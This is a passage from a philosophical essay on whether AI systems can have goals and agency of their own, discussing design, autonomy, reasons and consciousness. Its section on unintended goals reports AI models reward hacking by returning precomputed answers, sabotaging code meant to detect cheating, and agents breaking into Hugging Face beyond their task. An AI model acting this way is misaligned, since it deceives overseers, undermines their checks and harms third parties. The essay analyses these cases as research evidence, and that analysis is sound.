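She is right about the intentions, but they don't settle whose goals a cow pursues. A cow looks for grass and tries to stay near her calf. Her body produces surplus milk, but producing it isn't one of her goals. So the farmer's purpose explains much about her body without replacing her own goals.

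A sheepdog is a harder case for Popa, because breeders shaped what it wants. They bred from dogs that were keen to gather sheep, and many of the descendants will try to round up ducks or children when there are no sheep around. The breeders' purposes explain why a dog has this urge, but it would be strange to say that the urge belongs to them rather than to the dog.

Domestication also shows that an animal can serve someone else's purpose while keeping its own. Riegler says that people turned the horse into a vehicle. He also cites Jared Diamond's finding that people managed to domesticate only 14 of 148 mammal species. Some of the obstacles were practical, such as the elephant's slow growth, but others came from how the animals tended to behave. Deer panic, and antelopes have no leader whose place a person could take. These difficulties make sense if the animals had aims and fears before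 anyone tried to use them.

Unlike the horse, the AI systems Popa has in mind had no goals before someone designed them. But this does not distinguish their goals from the sheepdog's urge to herd or a person's basic desires. Nobody chooses to like sugar or to fear falling. If having a goal of one's own required choosing it, each choice would have to serve an earlier goal that was also chosen, so nobody could ever have a first goal.

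Popa says that survival and reproduction count as an animal's own goals within a biological framework, but not that the animal chooses them. This suggests that the goals are the animal's own because they don't come from anyone else's purposes. If that is the whole explanation, step 2 of her argument is true of artificial systems by definition, and no finding about their internal workings could count against it. It would also have the odd consequence that if chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium to break down a pollutant, the copy's goals would belong to the chemists, while the natural bacterium's would be its own. Those who think that an organism's norms come from its need to maintain itself would say that both bacteria have goals of their own.

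Under the selected-effect theory, what a trait is for can also differ from what a creature pursues. The human taste for sweetness probably evolved because it led our ancestors to energy-rich food. A woman who puts artificial sweetener in her coffee gets the sweet drink she wanted but almost no energy, so she achieves her goal even though her taste for sweetness doesn't serve its function. Similarly, a system can come to pursue something other than what its designers trained it for.

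### Goals that nobody intended

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It got a reward when the character touched a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level.

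The researchers then tested the program on levels with the coin somewhere else. The character still handled the obstacles competently, but it often went past the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

The designers had not made a mistake in the reward, which was for touching the coin and nothing else. The trouble was that two goals fitted the training levels equally well. If R(coin) is the reward a program would earn in a level by heading for the coin, and R(end) is the reward it would earn by heading for the end, then in every training level

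R(coin) = R(end).

Training changes the network only through the rewards it earns, and those rewards did not favour reaching the coin over reaching the end of the level. Other features of the network and the game led it towards the end of the level, which was perhaps easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels, the network missed it less often.

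In another of their experiments, a program earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were fewer keys than chests, so collecting every key was a good policy. In levels with plenty of keys, the program kept collecting them even after it had more than it could use.

The CoinRun program gets its character round obstacles in levels it has never encountered, so its behaviour is more flexible than one would expect if it had no goal and had only learned a habit of moving right. The experiment shows that this behaviour is organised around one outcome and not another, which is roughly what Popa means when she says that a system may behave "as if" it is following a goal. It doesn't show that the network represents the end of the level as something to reach.

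CoinRun is a simple game, and the network was small by present standards. The evidence about language models is harder to interpret because nobody can list all the goals that would fit their training. In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR asked the model ten times whether such conduct fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This makes a simple misunderstanding of the task less likely, though the model's answers don't prove what guided its earlier behaviour.

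In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested what else a model might learn when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

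When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the sabotage and other bad behaviour did not follow. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, so what the model learned did not depend on the rewards alone. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about the cheats, the experiment doesn't show how often such things happen in ordinary training.

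Similar conduct has since occurred outside such experiments. In the break-in at Hugging Face, if METR's reading is right, the agents were pursuing something that was not part of the task OpenAI had given them.

### Whether an unintended goal belongs to the system

These systems' goals are independent in one sense, because the systems pursue ends that their designers did not have in mind. But a goal can be unintended without belonging to the system. If an electrician wires a thermostat wrongly, so that it holds the room at 12 degrees instead of 20, the fact that nobody wanted 12 degrees does not mean that the thermostat wanted it.

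The claim that designers "gave" a system its goals is ambiguous in the same way as Samuel's remark about what people put into a machine. The designers of the CoinRun experiment didn't choose "reach the end" as the program's goal, but they did put the coin there every time, which is largely why the program heads for the end. The program's goal is therefore independent of their intentions, though it still depends on what they did.

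Popa treats unintended behaviour as a failure to serve the designers' goals, and says that designers should look for such failures and correct them. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open whose goal a system is pursuing when it fails in an organised way. In CoinRun, the designers' goal explains why they trained the program, but not why the character runs past the coin.

Language models complicate this further because much of what they learn comes from people who had no part in designing them. Noller argues that the data behind AI systems carry human purposes, mostly through language, and that anyone who publishes a text online may be contributing to them. He concludes that AI extends human agency. Suppose a model learns from millions of online conversations to flatter people. The habit comes from humans, so it arguably fits Popa's claim that artificial agency depends on human goals.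 But it does not fit her reason for holding the designers responsible, because flattering people was never their goal. They may well be responsible anyway, because they trained the model on those conversations and released it.

A goal therefore does not belong to a system merely because its designers did not intend it. One possible further requirement is that the goal fit with the system's other values, so that the system would keep it on reflection. A person's desires can pass this test, and if they do, it may not matter where they came from. Philosophers have examined this possibility by imagining people designed by someone else.

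### A person made to order

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a being called Diana, who lives in a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, and it grows into a man named Ernie. At thirty, Ernie thinks carefully, judges that a certain act would be best, and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

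Ernie is rational and has excellent self-control. Nobody interferes with him after his conception, and he has never heard of Diana. If we met him, we would say his goals were his own. But Diana made him so that he would perform a particular act, and many people feel he isn't really free or responsible.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) uses the story to ask whether design rules out autonomy. By autonomy he means enough self-rule for a person to be responsible for what she does. He responds to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who argue that robots cannot be morally responsible even if they have every ability a moral agent needs. In their view, programming a robot is too much like manipulating a person, because other agents have given the robot its character.

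To compare Ernie fairly with a robot, Gudmunsen considers a version of the story in which Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do. In the original, she might be interested in only one act, leaving him free in the rest of his life. Building a robot is more like the revised version, since a robot's design explains most of its behaviour.

In another of Mele's stories, the manipulation comes later. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth has other interests, and their dean wants her to be more like Ann. One night scientists replace Beth's values with a copy of Ann's. Beth wakes up keen to work and entirely happy about it. Ann and Beth now have the same values and reason in the same way, so if Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, the difference must lie in their pasts.

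Some philosophers think that responsibility depends only on a person's present structure. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for actions whose motives they identify with, however they came to have those motives. Gary Watson similarly sees no relevant difference between being determined by nature and being determined by someone's plan. Others, including John Martin Fischer, think that the right history is also necessary. But Fischer treats Ernie and Beth differently, because the scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas Ernie had none before Diana made him, so his way of making decisions has always been his own.

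| View | Beth, whom scientists changed as an adult | Ernie, whom Diana designed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson: only present structure matters | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer: history matters, but design need not be the wrong history | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Gudmunsen: history matters, and design is usually the wrong history | Not responsible | Not responsible |

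Most AI systems resemble Ernie more than Beth, because they have no earlier values for a designer to override. On Fischer's view, then, being designed would not by itself prevent a system's goals from being its own. One could make an exception when a developer retrains a finished system to want something else, if the system had values before the retraining.

Anyone who thinks that Ernie is not autonomous must explain why the rest of us are. We didn't choose our genes or our upbringing, and if the universe is deterministic, events before our birth settled what we would do just as surely as Diana settled what Ernie would do. Supporters of machine responsibility often make the same point against Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that any condition that rules out machines because of where they came from seems likely to rule out human beings too.

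### Gudmunsen's test

Gudmunsen thinks a suitable condition can separate the two. He takes the idea of an action's causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An action has many causes, and its source is the one most strongly and reliably connected with it across a range of circumstances. When a woman decides to go home and goes, her decision is normally the source, because if she had decided to stay, she would have stayed. But if a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper would be the source.

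Deery and Nahmias think that people lose their autonomy when the source of their actions lies outside them. Gudmunsen narrows this to cases where the source is what another agent did, so natural causes and chance do not undermine autonomy. Diana is the source of Ernie's actions because she would have built a different zygote if she had needed to in order to get the result she wanted. Ordinary parents are not the source of their child's actions. Chance and biology determine which genes the child gets, so the parents' decision to have a child is only weakly connected to what the child later does.

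The other agent need not intend the result. Gudmunsen agrees with Fischer that it would be strange if a designer's private intentions made the difference. In cases of goal misgeneralisation, this means a system cannot become autonomous just through its designers' mistakes. If the placement of the coin is the source of the CoinRun program's behaviour, the program fails the condition even though no one meant it to run to the end.

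Gudmunsen's condition also has an uncomfortable result, which he accepts. Suppose a freak electrical field, rather than scientists, changes Beth's values overnight. The effect on her is the same, but no agent caused it, so by his condition she is still autonomous. He compares this with moral luck, such as the luck of being born in a particular country, which we do not usually think excuses people. But the comparison seems weak, because where someone is born helps to form her values, while the field replaces values she already has. Frankfurt and Watson would say that Beth is either autonomous in both cases or in neither.

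The condition seems better suited to deciding whether one agent is under another's control. Diana controls Ernie, whereas an electrical field doesn't control anyone. One can object to being controlled by someone even if the alternative is to be influenced by blind forces. But freedom from other people's control isn't the same as having goals of one's own. Ernie deliberates, acts on his own judgement and would stand by his choices, so it seems natural to say that he has goals, even if he lacks responsibility because of Diana.

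Gudmunsen's condition implies that designing a machine usually prevents it from being autonomous, but doesn't have to. He thinks it does so in all existing systems and in those that standard machine learning produces. Wanting to build an autonomous machine does not help, because the designer still has to decide what it can perceive and do, and its actions will trace back to those decisions. Choosing its desires at random from a list does not help much either if the designer wrote the list. He suspects that a machine with entirely random desires would not be a coherent agent.

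Gudmunsen sees more hope in artificial evolution, because evolutionary forces could then be the source of what the system does. The method that produced the xenobots would probably not qualify, because the researchers chose the task. If they had chosen a different one, the algorithm would have found a design for that instead. He says much of what is called evolution in machine learning has this problem.

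In what might be a better experiment, a researcher would fill a computer's memory with small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and give them no task or score. Programs that copied themselves faster or took memory from others would become more common. After millions of generations, some might search for free memory and avoid rivals. These programs would have an evolutionary history, which Popa says artificial life forms lack, and the selected-effect theory would apply to them without reference to what the researcher wanted.

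She would still have chosen the size of the memory, the rate of errors and the instructions the programs can use. Whether she is the source of their behaviour depends on how reliably these choices lead to it. If she could get hunters whenever she wanted by adjusting the error rate, her position would be similar to Diana's. If each run produced different behaviour and she could not control it, her choices would be more like those of a couple who decide to have a child. So on Gudmunsen's condition, a designer can make a system autonomous only by giving up most of her influence over its goals, which is close to the paradox Riegler described.

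Someone who thinks that only present structure matters does not have to accept this consequence. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility. On Frankfurt's theory, for instance, a developer could choose all of a system's goals in advance, and they would still be the system's own if it identified with them the way people identify with theirs. Nothing in the CoinRun experiment suggests that the program had any attitude toward reaching the end of the level. A language model can write that it stands by its goals, but this is weak evidence that it does, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people say such things about themselves.

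## What agency requires besides independence

A river runs without supervision on a course nobody planned, wearing away its banks and sometimes moving to a new bed. It has no designer, so it is more independent of designers than any program could be. But few people would say that it acts when it floods a field.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung imagines a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It depends on nobody for its behaviour and can knock things over, but Dung denies that it is an agent because it has no goal.

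In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". Nothing seems to be up to a river. This describes what a river lacks but doesn't explain what makes something up to a system. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in reasons, patterns of behaviour, learning and consciousness.

### Acting for a reason

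The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the most familiar view the standard conception, which explains action in terms of doing things intentionally. A woman who digs her garden and destroys an ants' nest by accident has still acted, because she was digging intentionally.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern discussion, held that people act intentionally when it makes sense to ask them "Why?" and expect a reason. A man working a pump, for example, might answer that he is filling the tank. He also knows what he is doing without having to watch his arms, which Anscombe called knowing "without observation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An AI agent can answer "Why?" too, but its answer is weak evidence that it had a reason, just as its endorsement of its own goals would be.

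Donald Davidson added a theory of what makes an action intentional. In his view, a reason consists of a desire, or a similar attitude, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. The person acts for that reason only if the desire and the belief cause the action. Suppose a woman closes a window her brother opened, and she wants both to be warm and to annoy him. Either desire would justify closing the window, so something else must determine which was her reason. Davidson held that her reason was the desire that caused her to close it.

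The main difficulty is that a desire and a belief can cause what someone does without making it intentional. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Defenders of the theory therefore say that the mental states must cause the action in the right way, but they have not agreed on what that way is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Anscombe, think that nobody can explain action by combining simpler parts like these.

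A programmer can write a program in which an entry labelled "desire" causes an output, but the label does not make the entry a desire. For the program to have reasons, its internal states must be about something. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) distinguishes internal from external intentionality, as Powers does. Longin thinks that current AI systems have only the external kind, which people supply, so they fail Davidson's test.

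He relies partly on John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside find his answers sensible, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

This is a good argument against the idea that symbols acquire a meaning just because a program rearranges them. It is less convincing for a robot that updates an estimate of its own position as it moves and hits a wall when the estimate is wrong. The estimate seems to be about the robot's position even if nobody ever reads it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod makes a similar case for language models, using Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their meaning from the functions they perform. On this view, if a model produces words by using a mapping between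 its internal states and the world, its words are about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that the model might do this unintentionally. So a model's sentence containing the word "Paris" could be about the city without the model believing anything.

The standard conception may also require too much of agents in general. Longin points out that people do many everyday things automatically, and that we think of young children as agents even when they lack the required mental states.

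### Prediction by beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett offered a way to ascribe beliefs to a system without first finding them inside it. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program would take a human opponent far too long. The opponent can more easily assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense, and then predict that it will probably take an undefended queen. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thinks that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

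The usual objection is that this makes a thermostat a believer. We can predict what it will do by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. Dennett accepted a mild version of this conclusion and held that the thermostat differs from us in degree. One could also answer that talk of belief is unnecessary here, because the rule "it switches on below 20" predicts everything the thermostat does, whereas nobody has such a short rule for the chess computer.

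That answer makes belief depend on what the predictor can work out. A being that could calculate how every particle in a woman's body will move would not need to ascribe beliefs to her either. Dennett replied that this being would miss a real pattern. She might hail a taxi, phone for one or ask a friend to stop one, and these movements have little in common except that they all come from her wanting a taxi. The reply is convincing, but it means that beliefs depend on how a system's behaviour is organised and not just on whether somebody finds it useful to ascribe them.

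*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this approach to current systems. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to bring about. It finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have both. If ascribing agency to these systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what they do, that is at least good evidence that they are agents.

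The same paper considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, whereas beliefs are supposed to be stable, or may be only a "stochastic parrot" that recombines text it has seen. If a man tells one person that a bridge is safe and another that it is about to collapse, then drives across it without hesitation, his driving is better evidence of what he believes than either remark. Researchers can test a model similarly by asking it the same question in many forms, giving it a task in which the answer matters, and checking whether its actions fit its answers. The results might differ between models, so the objection can't show that all of them lack beliefs.

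### Learning to pursue a goal

Machine learning researchers use the word "agent" for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, but not for systems trained by supervised learning, which compares each output with a correct answer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this usage is right.

Both kinds of system meet the conditions for agency that he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because both learn to produce different outputs for different inputs. Butlin thinks the important difference is in how an output affects what comes next. When a postcode reader misreads one envelope, the next envelope looks the same as it would have anyway. A draughts program's move changes the position it will face on its next turn, and its training rewards it for how well the whole game goes. Researchers usually write the total reward as

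G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count.

Suppose a designer gives the program 1 point for each piece it captures and subtracts 1 for each piece it loses. One move captures a piece but loses two on the following turn. Another gives up a piece and then captures two on the following turn. With γ at 0.9, the first move is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the second is worth −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. A program that learns to maximise G will learn to make the sacrifice, which is bad in itself but leads to something better. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks it is what makes reinforcement-learning systems agents.

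Someone could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first one's moves. If the copy were perfect, it would make the same sacrifices and win as often, but on Butlin's account only the first network would be an agent, which is strange. Butlin could say that the first network makes a sacrifice because of where it leads, while the copy makes it because it matches an example. This is a real difference in how the two came to play as they do, but it doesn't affect their opponents.

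Developers train language models to predict text, then train them further with rewards. On Butlin's account, the first stage would not produce an agent, but the second might. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada also treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and asks separately whether such a system can be responsible for what it does.

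Butlin later made a stronger claim, which Dung discusses. Some reinforcement-learning systems contain a model of their environment and use it to work out the expected value of each action a:

EV(a) = Σ P(o|a) × V(o).

Here P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Butlin argues that such a system acts for reasons, because it represents facts that, given its goals, count in favour of its actions.

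Psychologists test for something similar in animals. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, experimenters make it associate that food with illness, away from the lever. If the rat then presses less, it was taking the food's value into account, but if it presses as much as before, pressing has become a habit. One could test a draughts program by changing its goal to losing all its pieces. A program that chose moves by evaluating their outcomes would change its play at once, while one that had only stored a value for each move would keep making the moves it had learned for winning until somebody retrained it.

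Dung accepts that this is a more demanding kind of goal pursuit but doubts that it amounts to acting for reasons. When a woman picks up a cup, her brain may calculate the results of different hand movements without her awareness. We would not normally call those calculations her reasons.

### Consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma holds that a moral agent must be conscious. Gudmunsen reports two arguments Himma gave in 2009. One is that nobody can reward or punish something that is not conscious, so it cannot be accountable. The other is that a moral agent must be able to deliberate, and deliberating means reasoning consciously. Carissa Véliz argues for the same conclusion by imagining a philosophical zombie, an exact physical copy of a person but without experiences. She thinks a zombie could harm people but could not value anything, and so could not act for moral reasons.

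A well-known reply, similar to Floridi's argument about mental states, is that if we don't know who is conscious, our judgements about who is a moral agent can't depend on consciousness, so it can't be a condition of moral agency. Mark Coeckelbergh adds that in everyday life we blame people based on how they appear to us, without examining their minds.

There are two good answers to this. First, we have strong evidence that other people are conscious, because their bodies, brains and evolutionary history are like ours. Second, as with Floridi's version, a requirement can hold even when we can't check whether something meets it. Himma accordingly says we are not justified in calling a being a moral agent if we can't tell whether it is conscious.

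Gudmunsen grants that people know other people are conscious, and restricts the reply to non-humans. The restricted reply seems to work better for agency in general than for moral agency. People confidently say that a spider is building a web or that a bee is looking for its nest, though most have no firm opinion about whether spiders or bees feel anything. This suggests that the ordinary idea of an agent does not include consciousness. But people have no such settled habit of treating non-humans as moral agents, so the reply is weaker against Himma's claim, which is about moral agency.

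Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also conclude that basic agency does not necessarily require consciousness. Their reason is that a bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from poisons without being aware of anything. Anyone who objects that nothing can matter to a bacterium if it feels nothing would have to say either that bacteria feel something or that they have no goals, and neither is easy to establish.

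Dung leaves consciousness out of his account partly because it is so hard to investigate, and a definition of agency that included it would be just as hard to apply. This practical reason doesn't show that a system could have every other feature of agency without being conscious. Dung treats whether such a system is possible as an open empirical question.

### A profile in place of a yes or no

Dung thinks that no single condition does everything people want from the idea of agency. He proposes describing each system by its level on five dimensions:

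- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, there are states that the system keeps seeking or restoring, and saying so helps to explain its behaviour. At a high level, it works out what to do from the value of possible outcomes.
- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system starts its own behaviour. A highly autonomous one also relies mostly on learning and can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it.
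- **Direct impact on the world**, which he calls efficacy. A system has none if it only gives information to people who then act. It has little if it acts under supervision or in a virtual world, and a lot if it acts on the physical world without help.
- **Long-term planning.** The minimum is having learned that some results are worth achieving because of what they lead to. Systems score higher the further ahead they can plan.
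- **Acting for reasons.** Dung's proposal is that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and then endorse or revise them.

A person can score high on one dimension of agency and low on another. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, plans and reasons as well as anyone but has almost no direct effect on the world.

Dung's definitions suggest the following ratings for a thermostat, a draughts program that learns from its own games, and an AI agent that fixes bugs. A question mark means the rating is open to reasonable dispute.

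| Dimension | Thermostat | Draughts program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal (?) | Minimal, or high if it calculates from outcomes | At least minimal, perhaps high (?) |
| Autonomy | Minimal (?) | Minimal (?) | Minimal (?) |
| Direct impact | High (?) | Low | Low or high (?) |
| Long-term planning | None | Minimal | Above minimal (?) |
| Acting for reasons | None | None (?) | Unclear (?) |

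The thermostat's whole profile depends on whether it has a goal, which is doubtful. It restores the room's temperature whenever somebody opens a window, which fits Dung's description of a goal. But ascribing a goal to it helps so little with prediction that he might treat it like a pocket calculator, which he says has no goals. The thermostat would then score zero on all the other dimensions, because he holds that they presuppose a goal, and it would not be an agent. If it does have a goal, it has more direct impact than the draughts program because it heats a real room without anyone's help.

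It is unclear whether the draughts program is autonomous, because it learns its own way of playing but may wait for somebody to start a game. It is also unclear whether the program lacks reasons, since Butlin would say it has them if it uses a model of the game to choose its moves.

Dung denied that ChatGPT had even minimal autonomy because it did nothing until someone typed a prompt. An AI agent also waits for a task, but it may then take hundreds of steps without another instruction. Its rating for direct impact depends on whether deleting a company's records counts as changing the world or only a virtual environment. METR's time horizons measure which tasks a system can finish. They seem to support a high rating for planning, but a system might finish a long task by repeatedly choosing a sensible next step, without planning far ahead.

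The profile makes some comparisons easier. Under Dung's rule, as with Boden's three aspects of autonomy, one system ranks above another if it is higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. The AI agent therefore probably ranks above the draughts program. If the thermostat has a goal, it can't be ranked against the draughts program, because each is higher than the other on some dimension. People who disagree about the word "agent" could still agree on these comparisons.

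However, the profile does not settle the older disputes about goals and reasons. The rating for goals relies on Dennett's view, so anyone who rejects that view will reject the rating. The rating for reasons requires deciding whether a program has beliefs. Dung also assumes that artificial systems could be agents, because an account that excluded them could not describe how they differ. Jaeger, who thinks that only self-making systems can be agents, could reply that the profile is useful for comparing machines but measures something other than agency.

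Others think a yes or no on agency is unavoidable. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that calling something an agent changes how we treat it. We rely on machines but keep safeguards, whereas we trust other people to understand why something is wrong. They are right that decisions often need a cut-off, but different decisions need different ones. A company deciding whether a person must approve a system's actions needs to know about the system's impact and planning. A court deciding whether to blame the system would need to know whether it acts for reasons.

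### AI agents built on language models

In the same 2024 paper, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the best language models of the time were not agents yet. In their model, an agent's actions always depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and those actions then change all three. They thought developers might get closer to agency by combining language models with a design that gave simulated characters a memory and with modules from a system that carried out chemistry experiments.

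Most modern AI agents already have components for memory, planning, tool use and continual adaptation, according to *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026). The 2024 conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to current systems.

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI has even basic agency, because it pursues objectives that people set in advance and does not learn from experience as it happens. The objection about learning applies better to a chatbot that answers one question than to an AI agent that changes its approach after an error message.

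Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium that the Canadian AI consortium IVADO organised in May 2026. Anandi Hattiangadi argued there that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. She is right to distrust their resemblance to human behaviour. But researchers cannot infer what kinds of internal states a model developed just from knowing that it learned from statistical patterns, so they have to study the model itself.

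Xabier Barandiaran suggested at the same event that current AI is intelligence without agency, reversing Floridi's description of it as agency without intelligence. His reason is that language models do not maintain themselves and no outcome matters to them. Clémence Bergerot, another speaker, applied the same three conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity and found rudimentary forms of each in reinforcement learning. They differ mainly because she counts a reward that designers chose as a limited kind of norm.

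Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are agents because of how they produce text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the same question will get different answers at different times. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, and that a model neither owns its outputs as commitments nor produces them for reasons.

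The point about variation is correct, but a choice could also be made outside the draw. Developers can make the software always take the most probable option, and an AI agent run this way could still compare two repairs and use the better one. If it chooses anything, it does so in the calculation that makes one option more probable than the other. Keshet's remark about commitments raises a harder problem. A person who promises to finish a repair can be criticised for breaking her word, but it is unclear what would count as the model, rather than the company behind it, keeping or breaking a promise.

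On the other side, Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities: representing one's situation, having goals, assigning expected values to options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from the difference between what was expected and what happened, and doing all this more or less independently. They compare a grain of sand in a current with the larva of a sponge. Both drift in similar ways, but the larva also swims towards light, avoids threats and looks for a place to settle, so its movements make sense as parts of a task. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, and they see little reason to deny that the larva and the robot are agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind.

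They distinguish a language model that only answers prompts from an AI agent built on one. Such an agent, if asked to buy a cinema ticket, might check the listings, read reviews, consider which films the user has liked and pay for the ticket, without instructions for each step. They accept that people still set most of the agent's goals and see little reason to think it has experiences. They conclude that laws and principles for AI should take its agency "seriously as agency". They compare AI agents with companies, which the law holds accountable although a company has no single mind.

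*Agency as a functional kind*, published in *Mind & Language* in February 2026, offers a simpler criterion. It identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, and allows that artificial systems might have it. An AI agent would show some of this ability if it worked out which tests would fail after each of two possible repairs to a program and chose accordingly. Chai and Railton think that language models can handle "What if?" questions but that their reasoning about them is still relatively shallow.

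Jeff Sebo, who also spoke at the IVADO symposium, recommended dropping the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents. Facal reports that he distinguishes minimal agency, which involves pursuing goals and adapting, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in the light of reasons. METR explains the break-in at Hugging Face by ascribing a goal to the agents. Without mentioning a goal, it would be hard to describe so briefly what hundreds of them did, which is a good reason to ascribe minimal agency to them. This does not settle whether they also had beliefs about the test. Hattiangadi could accept METR's explanation as a useful summary and still deny that they did.
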